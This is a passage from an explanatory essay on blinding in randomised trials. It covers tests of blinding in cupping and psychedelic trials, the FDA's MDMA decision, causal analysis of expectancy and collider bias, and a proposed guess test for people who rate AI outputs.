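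Random guessing in both groups seems to be uncommon. Kolahi and his co-authors report a review that applied the 0.2 threshold to 63 trials that had collected guesses. Both groups were close to random in only 10 trials. In 18, both groups tended to guess correctly, and in another 11, both tended to say they had the active treatment, as the 30 kHz volunteers did.

### What a late guess measures

A patient whose back stops hurting may conclude that she had the real treatment. If the treatment works, she will often be right, even if she noticed nothing unusual during it.

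Suppose 70 of 100 patients improve on a treatment and 40 of 100 improve on its sham. Nobody can feel any difference between the two, so everyone who improved guesses "real" and everyone else guesses "sham". The real group has 70 right and 30 wrong, for a Bang index of 0.40. The sham group has 60 right and 40 wrong, for an index of 0.20. A researcher might conclude that the blinding was poor, even though the patients' only clue to their group was whether they had improved.

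The same numbers could also arise if the treatment were useless but patients recognised it by its sensations, expected to get better and then reported that they had. Guesses and pain scores collected together at the end can't show whether the guess or the improvement came first.

The two groups in the fibromyalgia trial improved about equally, so improvement is unlikely to explain the patients' guesses. They presumably relied mostly on the suction. A guess made late in a trial is therefore easier to interpret when the trial finds no benefit than when it finds a large one.

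Asking earlier would help, but only if patients have already had a chance to notice the treatment. Arandjelović points out that at the very start of a trial, nothing could yet have given the treatment away. For cupping, the best time to ask is probably just after the first session, when patients have felt the cups but have had little time to improve. However, the question may make them suspicious for the rest of the trial. Kolahi and his co-authors recommend asking early only "with great caution", and then again at the end.

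They also describe a different approach. A team led by Judy Rees compared how beliefs changed in each group over the trial, whether or not those beliefs were correct. Asking at six points gave much the same result as asking at two, so two may be enough.

### Whether trials should test blinding at all

CONSORT is a checklist that many medical journals expect reports of randomised trials to follow. Its 2001 edition asked researchers to report how they had evaluated the success of blinding, if they had done so. Kolahi and his co-authors cite one survey in which only 31 of 1,599 blinded trials reported a test, and another in which only 15 of 191 gave any evidence that blinding had succeeded. The co-authors, including Bang, who devised one of the indices, wanted CONSORT to require a test in every blinded trial.

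The CONSORT group dropped its request for tests of blinding in the 2010 revision, because it saw little evidence to support them and doubted what they measured. The 2025 revision calls for trials to report who was blinded and how, but does not restore the item. TIDieR-Placebo, a separate guide to describing placebos and shams, recommends that trials measure blinding and report the result, as Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) note in *Blinding assessment in randomized sham-controlled trials of acupuncture*, their plan for a survey of such tests. A trial can therefore comply fully with CONSORT but omit a test that TIDieR-Placebo recommends.

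Opponents of testing reasonably object that if patients guess correctly because they got better, a poor blinding score could discredit a sound trial. The more effective the treatment, the worse the score would tend to be. Kolahi and his co-authors acknowledge this concern and report that some researchers regard end-of-trial tests as tests of hunches about efficacy.

That is a strong argument against using the index as a pass mark, but a weaker one against collecting the guesses. Readers can allow for an ambiguous answer if they know about it. Without the guesses from the fibromyalgia trial, they would have assumed that the cup with a hole in it blinded patients as well as it apparently did in the back-pain trial, and nobody would have had reason to look for a difference.

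Researchers can also make the answers less ambiguous by asking patients the reasons for their guesses. Kolahi and his co-authors advise finding out how any unblinding happened. "The cup let go after a few seconds" is evidence of a faulty sham, whereas "my back feels better" may only be evidence of an effective treatment. People don't always know what influenced them, so their explanations need some caution, but asking for them adds only one line to a questionnaire.

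### A guess test for people who rate AI outputs

Patwardhan and colleagues did not report asking GDPval's graders to guess whose work they were rating. In Turing tests, people do guess whether the source is a machine or a human, but the guess is the main result rather than a check on a separate rating of quality. The test below is a proposal adapted from the clinical methods.

After the last rating, researchers would show each rater a sample of the outputs again and ask who or what produced each one. The options should include every system in the study, a human if people did any of the work, and "don't know". A rater who chooses "don't know" would then have to pick one of the other options, as in the cholesterol trial. In a study like GDPval, which compares models with professionals, researchers would do better to ask first whether a person or a machine did the work, and then which machine.

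The rater should give her confidence in each guess, perhaps from 0 to 100%, and a short reason for it. She should also say whether she suspected the source before she scored. She may misremember, but there is no other way to separate a suspicion she had while rating from one she formed on the second reading.

Researchers should ask raters to guess who wrote the answers only after all the ratings are done. A rater who has to name the author of the first answer will probably look for clues in the second.

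#### The chance level

If k systems each wrote an equal share of the outputs, a rater who guesses at random will name the right system one time in k, or 25% of the time with four systems. If she sees two answers together and knows that they came from systems A and B, she has a 50% chance of assigning them correctly by guessing. If they could have come from any two of four systems, her chance of naming both correctly is one in twelve.

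The ordinary Bang index doesn't work with more than two options. With four systems, random guesses would be 25% right and 75% wrong, giving −0.50 when the answer should be zero. Dividing the wrong guesses by the number of wrong options fixes this:

Index for one system = share correct − share wrong ÷ (k − 1)

Suppose raters see 100 answers from one of four systems. They name the right system for 40 answers, name a wrong one for 30 and say they don't know for 30. The index is 0.40 − (0.30 ÷ 3), or 0.30, where 3 is the number of wrong systems they could have named. With two systems, the formula is the same as Bang's.

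As in the 30 kHz study, a single index can be misleading. If raters name the most famous system for almost everything, its index will be high even though they can't recognise its outputs. Researchers should therefore publish the full table of guesses, showing how often raters named each system for the outputs of every system. If some systems wrote more of the outputs than others, researchers should calculate the chance level from the table's totals, because a rater who always names the most common system will be right more than one time in k.

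Researchers could report how often raters were right at each level of confidence. This is more useful than adding confidence ratings to the index, where the weights would be as arbitrary as they were in the cholesterol trial. Raters who are 90% sure and right only a quarter of the time can't recognise the systems, but their scores may still be biased. A rater who wrongly believes an answer came from her favourite system may mark it as generously as if it had.

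#### Naming the favourite

A rater who is asked to guess which system wrote an answer may also name her favourite because she liked the answer, just as a patient who improves may infer that she had the real treatment. In a trial, researchers can avoid this problem by asking patients to guess after the first session, before they have had time to get better. Better timing can't solve it for raters, because they see the style and the quality of an answer in the same few minutes.

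Suppose two systems write in identical styles and system A wins 60% of the comparisons. If the raters have heard that A is better and always name it as the author of the answer they preferred, they will be right 60% of the time. That gives an index of 0.20, even though they cannot recognise either system's writing.

The comparisons that A lost would help show whether raters were guessing from quality or recognising A's style. Raters who simply attribute the better output to A will name the wrong system every time, while those who know A's style will still often be right. This check probably understates recognition if knowing the source affects the scores, because fans of A who recognised its output would have been less likely to rate it below the other system's. Asking raters at the end which system they use most and which they think is best would also help.

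#### Why a separate group should guess as well

Kolahi and his co-authors recommend that, before a trial starts, people who will not take part in it try to tell the treatment from its control. Researchers could do the same with AI outputs by recruiting a second group from the same pool of experts, with similar experience of the systems, and asking them only to guess which system produced each output. The raters wouldn't hear the question before or during their work, so it couldn't prime them. The second group could also guess before the rating begins, giving the researchers time to remove a telltale filename or change the design.

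These guessers wouldn't have to score the answers, so they would have less reason to decide whether they liked them. Some would still assume that the best answer came from the best-known system, but the reasons they give for their guesses should help to show this. They would also be looking for clues, while raters busy checking a spreadsheet may not be, so they would probably recognise the systems more often than the raters did.

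The result would be most reassuring if the guessers did no better than chance and there were enough of them to make the estimate precise. Thirty experts who each judge twenty outputs provide 600 guesses, but these carry far less information than one guess from each of 600 people, because an expert who knows a system's usual patterns will be right repeatedly. If the guessers did well, the researchers would know that the outputs were recognisable, but they would need the raters' own answers to judge how many raters had noticed.

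## Trials of treatments that cannot be disguised

Psilocybin, the drug in magic mushrooms, is hard to disguise because a full dose changes what people see, feel and think for several hours. In a 2022 trial for alcohol use disorder, researchers gave 95 patients psychotherapy and two sessions with either psilocybin or diphenhydramine, an antihistamine they hoped would make patients drowsy enough to be unsure which drug they had taken. *Evidence versus expectancy* (Rucker, 2024) reports that 93.6% of the patients guessed correctly in the first session, and they were 88.5% certain on average. Their therapists guessed correctly in 92.4% of first sessions and 97.4% of second sessions.

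The share of patients who thought they had taken psilocybin was about 87 percentage points higher in the psilocybin group than in the control group, assuming every patient named one of the two drugs and the groups were about the same size. In the fibromyalgia trial, where blinding also failed, the equivalent gap was 55 points.

Patients given psilocybin drank heavily on 9.7% of days, compared with 23.6% for the control group (Kéri, 2026, *Psychedelic Safety and Clinical Outcomes Across Exposure Patterns*). Some of this large difference may come from patients knowing what they took.

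Most psychedelic trials don't check whether blinding worked. Diana Orsini, Josh Rosenblat and their colleagues at the University of Toronto reviewed 112 randomised trials of psychedelics and related drugs for *JAMA Psychiatry* in 2026. The university's account, Giroday's *Psychedelics 'promising but not prime time,' say researchers* (2026), reports that only 33 (29.5%) had assessed blinding. Blinding failed for more than 90% of participants in trials of psilocybin, LSD and ayahuasca, and for up to 85% in placebo-controlled trials of MDMA. These rates come only from trials that assessed blinding, but there is little reason to think it worked better in the others.

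Even so, 29.5% is high for medicine, since the surveys that Kolahi and his co-authors cite found tests of blinding in fewer than one in ten blinded trials. Such tests may also be becoming more common. *Virtual reality and psychedelics* mentions an earlier review in which only 8 of 81 psychedelic studies had evaluated blinding, though the two reviews may have counted different kinds of study.

### Active comparators

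Diphenhydramine was an active comparator, a control treatment that researchers choose because it also produces noticeable effects. When the control is an inert placebo, a patient who feels anything unusual can infer that she received the real drug. An active comparator should make that inference less reliable.

Another common control is niacin, a B vitamin that makes the skin flush. *Effect of psilocybin therapy on suicidal ideation, attempts, and deaths*, a meta-analysis, describes a psilocybin trial by Ross and colleagues that used 250 mg of niacin. Staff guessed the treatment correctly in 28 of 29 cases.

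A hot face or an afternoon of drowsiness feels little like hours of altered perception. Researchers also have to tell patients what to look for. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether companies may sell a drug, recommends in its draft guidance for these trials, *Psychedelic Drugs* (2023), that consent forms clearly describe changes in perception, cognition and judgment that may last many hours. A psilocybin patient has read a description of the effects in advance, unlike newcomers to cupping, who often couldn't interpret what they felt. *Modifying Informed Consent to Help Address Functional Unmasking in Psychedelic Clinical Trials* (2025) proposes addressing this problem by changing what participants learn when they consent.

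A stronger comparator would be more convincing, but it might also treat the illness. Kéri recommends drugs that reproduce some of the sensations without any therapeutic effect, but such a drug may not exist for psilocybin. Any drug that altered consciousness enough to pass for psilocybin could well affect mood too, and the trial would then underestimate the benefit of the treatment. Weak suction may have caused the same problem in the cupping trial by Teut and colleagues.

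### Low doses as controls

Researchers can also give everyone psilocybin and conceal only the amount. In a trial of 233 people with treatment-resistant depression, each patient had one session with 1, 10 or 25 mg. Three weeks later, the 25 mg group scored 6.6 points lower than the 1 mg group on the Montgomery–Åsberg, a 60-point depression scale that a clinician scores after an interview. The 10 mg group fell in between and did not differ significantly from the 1 mg group.

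The researchers did not measure blinding. Rucker thinks that having two perceptible doses probably confused patients and staff. This is reasonable for patients who had 10 or 25 mg, because someone who has never taken psilocybin would find it hard to tell those doses apart. But a patient who feels normal for the whole session can work out that she had 1 mg. In *A Randomized, Double-Blind, Placebo-Controlled Single-Ascending-Dose Study*, Levy-Cooperman, Sellers and colleagues (2026) gave healthy adults between 0.5 and 4 mg, and found that people noticed no more drug effect than with placebo until the dose reached 2.5 mg.

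Staff can often tell too. The meta-analysis that describes the niacin trial also covers a trial by Griffiths and colleagues with a low-dose control. All staff who were asked said the drug was psilocybin, which was true in both groups, but they rated the high dose 7.0 and the low dose 1.7 on a ten-point scale. *Classic serotonergic psychedelics for mood and depressive symptoms* lists this team's 2016 trial among those that reported successful blinding. Whether blinding appears successful depends on the question, because asking which drug someone took can't show whether staff could tell the groups apart when everyone took the same drug.

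Kéri's figures for five trials of 25 mg of psilocybin allow a rough comparison of controls. The week 6 results, from two of the trials, come from announcements by Compass Pathways, the company developing the drug.

| Control | Patients | Measured at | Advantage of 25 mg, in points (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Niacin | 104, major depression | Day 43 | 12.3 (7.2 to 17.5) |
| Niacin | 35, recurrent major depression | Day 8 | 7.3 (1.7 to 12.9) |
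| 1 mg psilocybin | 233, treatment-resistant depression | Week 3 | 6.6 (2.9 to 10.2) |
| 1 mg psilocybin, two sessions | 581, treatment-resistant depression | Week 6 | 3.8 (1.8 to 5.8) |
| Inert placebo | 258, treatment-resistant depression | Week 6 | 3.6 (1.5 to 5.7) |

The niacin trials show larger benefits than the others. They should show smaller ones if niacin hid the treatment well and hiding it removed a bias in psilocybin's favour. This is weak evidence, because the niacin trials were smaller and had different patients. The trials in the last two rows are easier to compare, because the same company ran both in the same illness. Their results are almost identical, as one would expect if 1 mg of psilocybin disguises the treatment no better than a placebo does, although patients had two sessions in one trial and one in the other.

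A 5 mg dose of psilocybin should disguise the treatment better, since people can feel it. The EPISODE trial compared 25 mg with 5 mg and with nicotinamide, a relative of niacin, in 144 people with treatment-resistant depression. Six weeks later, 17.0% of the 25 mg group had responded, as had 12.5% of the 5 mg group and 10.6% of the nicotinamide group. The difference between 25 mg and nicotinamide was not statistically significant, so the trial's plan ruled out formal tests of the other comparisons. So few patients responded that the data fit anything from a moderate disadvantage to a large benefit.

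### Naming several possible drugs

Levy-Cooperman and colleagues tried to make the sensations harder to interpret. During consent, their 56 volunteers heard and read that they might receive a placebo or any of five drugs: niacin, ibuprofen, the sedative alprazolam, the stimulant methylphenidate, or psilocybin. In fact, the team gave 42 of them psilocybin and the other 14 a placebo.

This gives people other explanations for the sensations instead of hiding them. The German cupping researchers did something similar when they said that suction usually fades. Drowsiness was the most common side effect, and a drowsy volunteer could easily have attributed it to alprazolam.

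Before the volunteers went home, the team asked them what they thought they had taken. The most common answer, from 23 of the 56, was that they didn't know. Only 3 of the 14 people on placebo thought they'd had a psychoactive drug. At doses of 2.5 mg and above, more people said their drug was certainly or probably psychoactive. Levy-Cooperman and colleagues conclude that the procedure worked, particularly at the lower doses.

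The lower doses hardly needed the list of drugs to disguise them. People who feel nothing will be unsure what they took, whatever the researchers have told them. The study had no group that was told the truth, so we can't tell how much the list added to the volunteers' uncertainty. At 3.5 mg, volunteers' peak ratings of feeling "high" averaged 72 out of 100, against 16 on placebo. A treatment dose of 25 mg is about seven times larger, and nobody would mistake its effects for those of ibuprofen.

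The method also depends on telling people something untrue. Levy-Cooperman and colleagues call it "authorized deception" because volunteers knew that researchers might conceal the identity of their drug and the team debriefed them before discharge. They accept that the ethics are still disputed and would prefer full openness wherever ordinary blinding works. Destoop, Mohr and colleagues (2025), in *Use of psychedelic treatments in psychiatric clinical practice*, a policy paper for the European Psychiatric Association, note that researchers had used this kind of cover story only with people who had no mental disorder. Patients deciding whether to come off their usual medicine for a trial have more at stake than healthy volunteers. Researchers could make the cover story true by giving each of the other drugs to a few participants, but the trial would need to be larger.

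### Giving the drug under anaesthesia

An unconscious patient can't notice a drug's effects. *Randomized trial of ketamine masked by surgical anesthesia in patients with depression* (Lii et al., 2023) used this fact to blind a trial of ketamine, an anaesthetic that can relieve depression within hours at lower doses but makes people who are awake feel detached from their bodies. The researchers gave 40 people with major depression an infusion of either ketamine or salt water while they were under general anaesthesia for routine surgery.

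Only about 37% of the patients later guessed their treatment correctly, no better than chance, so the blinding worked. Over the next three days, depression scores were 5.8 points lower with ketamine on the Montgomery–Åsberg scale, with a confidence interval from 13.3 points lower to 1.6 higher. The trial did not find a benefit, but the data are also consistent with a benefit twice the size of those in Compass's psilocybin trials.

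Caution is also needed because the anaesthetics might have blocked some of ketamine's effect or improved mood themselves. Ketamine may also work partly through the strange experience it causes, which these patients slept through. Rucker similarly suggests that psilocybin's benefits may depend on how the drug interacts with a patient's state of mind and surroundings. If so, anaesthesia would remove part of the treatment along with the clues to which treatment a patient received. Rucker also dismisses anaesthesia as impractical for psilocybin.

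### Outcome assessors who don't know

When patients and therapists know which treatment was given, researchers can still keep that information from the person who scores the result. The 233-patient psilocybin trial did this with raters who worked away from the clinics. The FDA's draft recommends central raters, or raters who watch video, who don't know which visit they are scoring. A rater who knew an interview was from the week after dosing might expect improvement, even without knowing the dose.

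Blinding the raters protects against bias. *Blinding outcome assessors in randomised controlled trials of psychological interventions* cites several studies in which trials with unblinded assessors exaggerated the benefits of treatment. But a depression rater mostly scores what the patient says. If a patient feels hopeful because she knows she had psilocybin, even a remote, fully blinded rater will accurately record that hope. The patient may also reveal her treatment to the rater by mentioning her visions.

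Therapists who can tell which treatment a patient received are a further problem, because many psychedelic trials continue with psychotherapy after the drug. In the alcohol trial's second sessions, 97.4% of therapists guessed correctly. The FDA prefers that whoever sits with the patient during the session takes no part in the later therapy. The new therapist would start without knowing the treatment, but a patient who wants to talk about the experience will presumably reveal it early on.

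### Equal knowledge

If patients will find out which treatment they are getting, researchers can make sure that both groups know. In an AI rating study, this might mean labelling every output. *Psychedelic Therapy vs Antidepressants for the Treatment of Depression* (Williams, Barnett and Szigeti, 2026) applied this idea to existing trials. It argued that psychedelic trials are open-label in practice, meaning that everyone knows who is getting what. They should therefore be compared with open-label trials of ordinary antidepressants, where patients also get any benefit of knowing they are on a real drug.

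The team found eight psychedelic trials with 249 patients and 16 open-label antidepressant trials with 7,921. They compared how much the treated patients improved on the 17-item Hamilton depression scale. Patients on antidepressants improved by 0.3 points more, with a confidence interval from 1.4 points in favour of psychedelics to 2.0 in favour of antidepressants. Szigeti told Colliver, in an article for the University of California, San Francisco, that he had wanted to show that psychedelics were still much better. He told ConsultantLive, a medical news site, that the result does not mean psychedelics are ineffective.

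Williams and colleagues then checked whether blinding affected results within each kind of treatment. Patients in open-label antidepressant trials improved by 1.3 points more than those in blinded ones. The researchers found no such gap for psychedelics, and took this to confirm that psychedelic trials are never truly blinded. They are probably right, given how often patients correctly guess which treatment they received, but this test adds little evidence because the confidence interval for psychedelics is nearly five points wide and easily includes a gap of 1.3.

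#### Objections to comparing across trials

Kéri considers the study a useful check on claims that psychedelics are far superior, but not proof that the two treatments are equal. The trials differed in their patients, the intensity and timing of treatment, and the amount of psychotherapy. Journals may also have been more willing to publish some kinds of results than others.

All these objections stem from the loss of randomisation. A randomised trial compares groups that should be alike at the start, but this analysis compares people who joined different studies, often years apart. It also has no untreated group like the one in the fibromyalgia trial, so it counts all of their improvement, including any that would have happened anyway.

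Some of the likely biases favour psychedelics and others work against them. Patients given psychedelics usually had many hours with a therapist, which should have helped them. Some may have joined a trial because several antidepressants had already failed, which would make them harder to treat.

Patients who know which treatment they are taking can still differ in how much they expect it to help. After years of excited headlines, patients who know they have taken psilocybin may expect far more improvement than those who know they have started an ordinary antidepressant. That would bias the comparison towards psychedelics, which makes the absence of any advantage more striking.

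A randomised head-to-head trial avoids most of these problems, but it can still leave the groups with unequal hopes. One such trial compared psilocybin with escitalopram, a common antidepressant, in 59 patients. To make the groups look alike, the researchers also gave the escitalopram patients two sessions with 1 mg of psilocybin. Patients' own ratings of their depression fell 2.0 points more with full-dose psilocybin, a difference that could be due to chance. Destoop and colleagues cite the observation that the escitalopram group did worse than placebo patients normally do in escitalopram trials. The proposed explanation is that these patients were disappointed because they had signed up for a psychedelic experience and did not have one.

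They also relay a suggestion to offer everyone the psychedelic after the main result has been recorded. This may reduce the control group's disappointment without removing it, as with the promise of later cupping in the fibromyalgia trial.

### The MDMA decision

The FDA had to decide how much this matters when Lykos Therapeutics asked it to approve MDMA (ecstasy) for post-traumatic stress disorder. The application relied on two trials, with 90 and 104 patients. All patients had the same psychotherapy, with either MDMA or an inert placebo. In the second trial, 71.2% of the MDMA group no longer had the disorder by the end, compared with 47.6% of the placebo group.

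In June 2024 the FDA's outside advisers voted 9 to 2 that the data did not show the MDMA treatment to be effective. Panel members raised concerns that included functional unblinding, because most patients could tell whether they had taken MDMA. The agency rejected the application that August and asked for another trial. Kéri, summarising the FDA's letter to the company, lists doubts about how long the benefit lasted, how the researchers had recorded side effects and run the trials, and patients' earlier use of MDMA. Psychiatric Times (2026) includes functional unblinding among the regulators' concerns. Earlier use would make unblinding worse, since people who have taken MDMA before should recognise it easily.

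Because the list includes so many faults, the decision does not show that the FDA would reject a drug for unblinding alone. Such a rule would be hard to apply consistently. Rucker points out that the main trials of olanzapine, a widely used antipsychotic, never reported whether blinding had worked, and that few people would expect it to have worked, given the drug's side effects. Nobody can fully blind patients to surgery or psychotherapy either, and doctors accept both.

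In draft guidance published in 2023, a year before the decision, the FDA warned that patients on an active drug will recognise it, and that those on placebo may get worse because they know they missed out. It recommended asking patients and raters to guess the treatment, and suggested running two trials with different weaknesses. One would compare low, middle and high doses without a placebo, to avoid disappointing anyone. The other would use a placebo, which gives a clearer picture of side effects. But if the low dose in the first trial is too small to feel, patients who receive it may be just as disappointed as those given a placebo.

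The FDA issued its final guidance on psychedelic trials in July 2026. Clinical Trials Arena's *FDA finalises psychedelic clinical trial guidance* reports that it puts more emphasis on reducing functional unblinding and expectancy bias. The draft had asked companies to measure benefit at 12 weeks and then follow patients openly for a year. According to Kéri, the final guidance recommends that the longer follow-up be blinded too, typically for 12 months. Keeping patients blinded that long will be difficult if more than 90% of them know what they took by the end of the first day.

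Kuntz (2026) reports in *NDA Submission Complete* that Compass Pathways completed its own application for psilocybin on 9 November 2026. One of the company's two main trials used a placebo and the other compared doses of 1, 10 and 25 mg, closely matching the pair of trials in the FDA's draft. When Kéri reviewed them, the company had announced the headline results but had not yet published the full reports needed to judge the blinding.

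## How a correct guess changes a result

A correct guess doesn't change a trial's result by itself. It has to change what the patient expects, and that expectation has to change how she feels, what she does or what she writes on the questionnaire. Loewinger, Stensrud and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Inference in Studies with Functional Unmasking*, draw these steps as a diagram, with letters for the variables and arrows for causes. ("Unmasking" is another word for unblinding.)

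Their example is an imaginary trial that randomly assigns people with depression to psilocybin or to methylphenidate, a stimulant that serves as the active comparator. The main variables are:

- A, the treatment (1 for psilocybin, 0 for methylphenidate)
- B, the patient's belief about which drug she took
- E, her expectancy after taking it
- Y, her depression six months later

Two paths lead from the treatment to the outcome:

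A → B → E → Y

A → Y

The drug can affect a patient's depression through two paths. On the longer path, the drug affects what she believes she took, which affects how much she expects to improve, and that expectation affects her depression. The direct path includes all the drug's effects on her depression that don't depend on changing that expectation. A standard trial compares average depression in the two groups, so its result combines both paths.

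Patients who correctly guess that they are in the control group can be disappointed and expect less improvement, which widens the gap between the groups just as extra hope among treated patients does. *How to set up a psychedelic study* (2025) cites a review in which placebo groups improved less in psychedelic trials than in trials of escitalopram, possibly for this reason.

### Why it matters that this is not confounding

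Psychedelic researchers often describe unblinding as confounding. Loewinger and colleagues quote a 2021 paper by Muthukumaraswamy, Forsyth and Lumley that calls psychedelic trials "likely confounded by de-blinding". In statistics, a confounder affects both who gets the treatment and how well they do. If hopeful patients could choose psilocybin, hope would be a confounder. In a randomised trial they can't choose, and belief and expectancy arise only after treatment is assigned. That makes them mediators, steps through which the treatment produces part of its effect.

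An unblinded trial can therefore still give a valid estimate of the total effect of assigning people to the treatment, including the effect of hope. Sceptics may see that hope as a nuisance and therapists may see it as part of how the treatment works, but both should want to know how large its effect is and how long it lasts.

The dispute is partly about the word "confounded". Researchers who use it mostly mean that the effects of the drug and of patients' expectations are mixed together, and Loewinger and colleagues agree that they can be. But the word can suggest the wrong remedy, because researchers usually deal with confounding by adjusting for patients' characteristics before treatment. Some have proposed adjusting for patients' expectations before treatment, or recruiting only people with modest expectations. Randomisation already balances those expectations on average. The groups'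 expectations diverge later, when one group starts hallucinating and the other doesn't.

### Blinding belief and blinding expectancy

A patient's knowledge of which treatment she got should bias her result only if she expects more from one treatment than from the other. Loewinger and colleagues imagine an open trial of two vitamin E supplements that feel the same and that nobody expects to differ. Belief about treatment is unblinded in this trial because every participant knows which supplement she is taking, but expectancy is blinded because she would expect the same from either.

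They worry more about the opposite case. Suppose people who have never taken a psychedelic are given a drug to smoke, either DMT, which is a psychedelic, or salvia, a different drug that also alters perception but can leave people feeling low. They can't tell which drug they had, so a guess test would show perfect blinding. But the salvia group may then expect to do badly, so DMT could appear to work better even if neither drug had any lasting benefit.

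Researchers should therefore choose an active comparator that patients can't identify and that leads them to expect a similar benefit. Comparing doses doesn't solve the problem either, because if patients expect more from a stronger experience, they can improve more at higher doses even when the drug itself does nothing for depression.

Participants' expectations can also diverge between treatment groups during a trial, even if the treatments were perfectly disguised at the start. Someone whose headache eases after an aspirin may conclude that she got the real pill, expect more relief and feel better still. Loewinger and colleagues call this efficacy-expectancy feedback. It can also make a treatment look less effective than it is. In another of their examples, vaccinated people notice that they aren't catching COVID-19, go to restaurants more often and so expose themselves to more infection.

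### Holding expectancy equal

The *controlled direct effect* is the difference between two treatments if expectancy were held at the same level for both. In symbols, it is:

E[Y(1, e) − Y(0, e)]

Y(1, e) is the outcome a patient would have if she received the treatment and had expectancy level e. Y(0, e) is the outcome she would have with the control and the same expectancy. The E in front of the bracket means the average over all patients, not expectancy.

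In the office experiment, the total effect of real coffee compared with decaf was two points of alertness. Suppose the manager made everybody equally confident that their cup would work, and the difference shrank to one point. The controlled direct effect of the caffeine would be one point at that level of confidence. The effect might be different at a lower level, so researchers should say which level they mean.

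Perfect blinding can make the extra step unnecessary. According to *Graphical models for mediation analysis* (2018), a placebo-controlled trial isolates the part of a drug's effect that doesn't pass through expectations if patients' expectations depend only on knowing that they may be receiving the drug, and the active ingredient doesn't affect those expectations. A treatment that patients can feel is likely to violate the second condition.

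#### How researchers could estimate it

The most direct method is to randomise expectancy as well as treatment. Loewinger and colleagues suggest also giving some patients, chosen at random, a fish-oil pill and telling them it may strengthen the antidepressant effect. Alternatively, patients could be told that the pill may weaken it. Researchers would then compare psilocybin with the control among patients who heard the same message. This would only approximate the controlled direct effect, because no message gives everyone exactly the same expectancy.

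Researchers can also estimate it from an ordinary trial, but they need stronger assumptions. They have to measure everything that affects both expectancy and the outcome, such as patients' hopes beforehand and their experience of the drug. Among patients who match on all of these factors and had the same treatment, any remaining differences in expectancy must be effectively random.

The groups also have to overlap in expectancy. If every psilocybin patient is hopeful and every placebo patient is gloomy, there are no hopeful placebo patients for comparison. Once patients begin to improve, the improvement affects both their expectancy and their final score, so researchers have to adjust for that early improvement too. This method is poorly suited to a psychedelic trial with a few dozen patients, nearly all of whom know what they took.

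In *Proximal Reconciliation of Conflicting Trials with Unmeasured Unblinding*, Xu, Olivas-Martinez and colleagues (2026) tried a version of it on two real trials of a hormone injection for preventing premature birth. In the first trial, the hormone reduced the rate of birth before 37 weeks by 18.6 percentage points. In the larger second trial, the rate was 1.2 points higher with the hormone, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Pain at the injection site was much more common in the first trial (34.1% of participants, against 4.2%), and swelling there was more common with the hormone than with the placebo. Perhaps patients or doctors in the first trial had worked out who was getting the hormone and acted on it.

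Neither trial had measured unblinding, so Xu and colleagues estimated what each would have found if no participant had reacted at the injection site. The effects barely changed, at −18.0 and −0.3 points, so unblinding does not seem to explain the conflict between the trials. These figures represent effects without unblinding only if the reactions affected births solely by revealing the treatment, and nothing else revealed it. Hope also seems less likely to change the date of a birth than a pain score.

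### Why researchers shouldn't compare only people who guessed alike

A simpler approach is to compare treated and control patients who made the same guess, to try to rule out belief as the explanation for any difference, but this comparison can reverse a true effect. At the FDA's 2024 advisory meeting on MDMA, a statistical consultant to Lykos presented the drug's effect separately for patients who thought they had taken it and patients who thought they hadn't.

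Suppose 100 patients get real cupping and 100 get a sham. Half of each group is hopeful by temperament and half is doubtful. With the sham, hopeful patients improve by 20 points and doubtful ones don't improve. Real cupping adds 2 points for everyone, and patients' guesses about which treatment they got have no effect on their pain.

Hopeful patients are also more likely to think they got the real treatment. With real cups, 45 of the 50 hopeful patients and 30 of the 50 doubtful ones guess "real". With sham cups, the numbers are 20 and 5.

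| Patients compared | Average improvement, real cups | Average improvement, sham cups | Apparent effect of cupping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 12 (100 patients) | 10 (100 patients) | 2 points better |
| Guessed "real" | 14 (75 patients) | 16 (25 patients) | 2 points worse |
| Guessed "sham" | 6 (25 patients) | 8 (75 patients) | 2 points worse |

In this example, cupping helps every patient but looks harmful when we compare patients who made the same guess, because hopeful patients do better and make up a smaller share of the real group. A sham cup mostly convinces people who are already hopeful, so 80% of the sham patients who guessed "real" are hopeful. A real cup convinces many doubters too, so only 60% of the patients in the real group who guessed "real" are hopeful. The real group also has a smaller share of hopeful patients among those who guessed "sham".

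Statisticians call this collider bias, because in a causal diagram the arrows from treatment and hopefulness "collide" at belief. Randomisation made the groups alike, but sorting patients by a belief they formed afterwards made the groups different again. If the researchers had measured hopefulness, they could have compared equally hopeful patients and recovered the 2 points. In a real trial, researchers may not know why patients guessed as they did.

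Loewinger and colleagues show the same reversal in simulated data, where a treatment that reduces post-traumatic stress appears to make it worse. The simulation shows that an analysis like the MDMA one can't establish whether the drug works, but it doesn't show that the MDMA result was the opposite of the true effect.

### What a null result can show when blinding fails

If we know which way expectancy pushes a result, we can set a limit on the direct effect without estimating it. In the fibromyalgia trial by Lauche and colleagues, most patients recognised which kind of cupping they had, but pain was only 3.0 points lower with real cupping than with the sham. Patients who recognised the real treatment probably hoped for more from it, which should have increased its advantage. If so, the direct effect of the suction was smaller than 3.0 points.

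A large advantage for real cupping would have been much harder to interpret, since either the suction or patients' hopes could have produced it. The finding of no clear difference is therefore more informative than a positive result from the same trial would have been. Real cupping was better than the sham on one secondary outcome, the bodily pain scale of a general health questionnaire, by 5.1 points (95% confidence interval 0.5 to 9.6). No other outcome differed between those groups, so this difference may be due to chance, but it could also reflect the hopes of patients who knew they had the stronger treatment.

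The argument assumes that patients given real cupping expected more benefit than those given the sham, but the trial measured expectancy only before treatment. Strong suction may have impressed patients, or it may have put some of them off, as salvia might. Two patients in the real group reported severely increased pain after cupping. The real group's higher ratings of benefit suggest that real cupping impressed patients more, but patients gave those ratings after they knew how they had done.

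Failed blinding could also have narrowed the gap if disappointed sham patients had taken more painkillers, but their diaries show little sign of this. Use of painkillers and other therapies was low and did not differ between the groups. Seven patients dropped out of each cupping group during treatment.

The wide confidence interval is a bigger weakness, because its upper limit of 9.9 points exceeds the 8 points that the researchers considered worthwhile. If expectancy had contributed 2 points to real cupping's advantage, subtracting them would lower the upper limit to 7.9. Even this small bias would make a worthwhile direct effect unlikely, but nobody knows whether expectancy contributed that much.

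Patients in the back-pain trial by Almeida Silva and colleagues couldn't tell the real cups from the sham ones. Converted to a 100-point scale, that trial's result favoured the sham by 6 points, while the fibromyalgia trial's result favoured real cupping by 3. We would expect a difference in this direction if recognising the real cups made them seem to work better, but the trials had different patients, and chance alone could produce a gap of that size.

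### How much unblinded trials exaggerate on average

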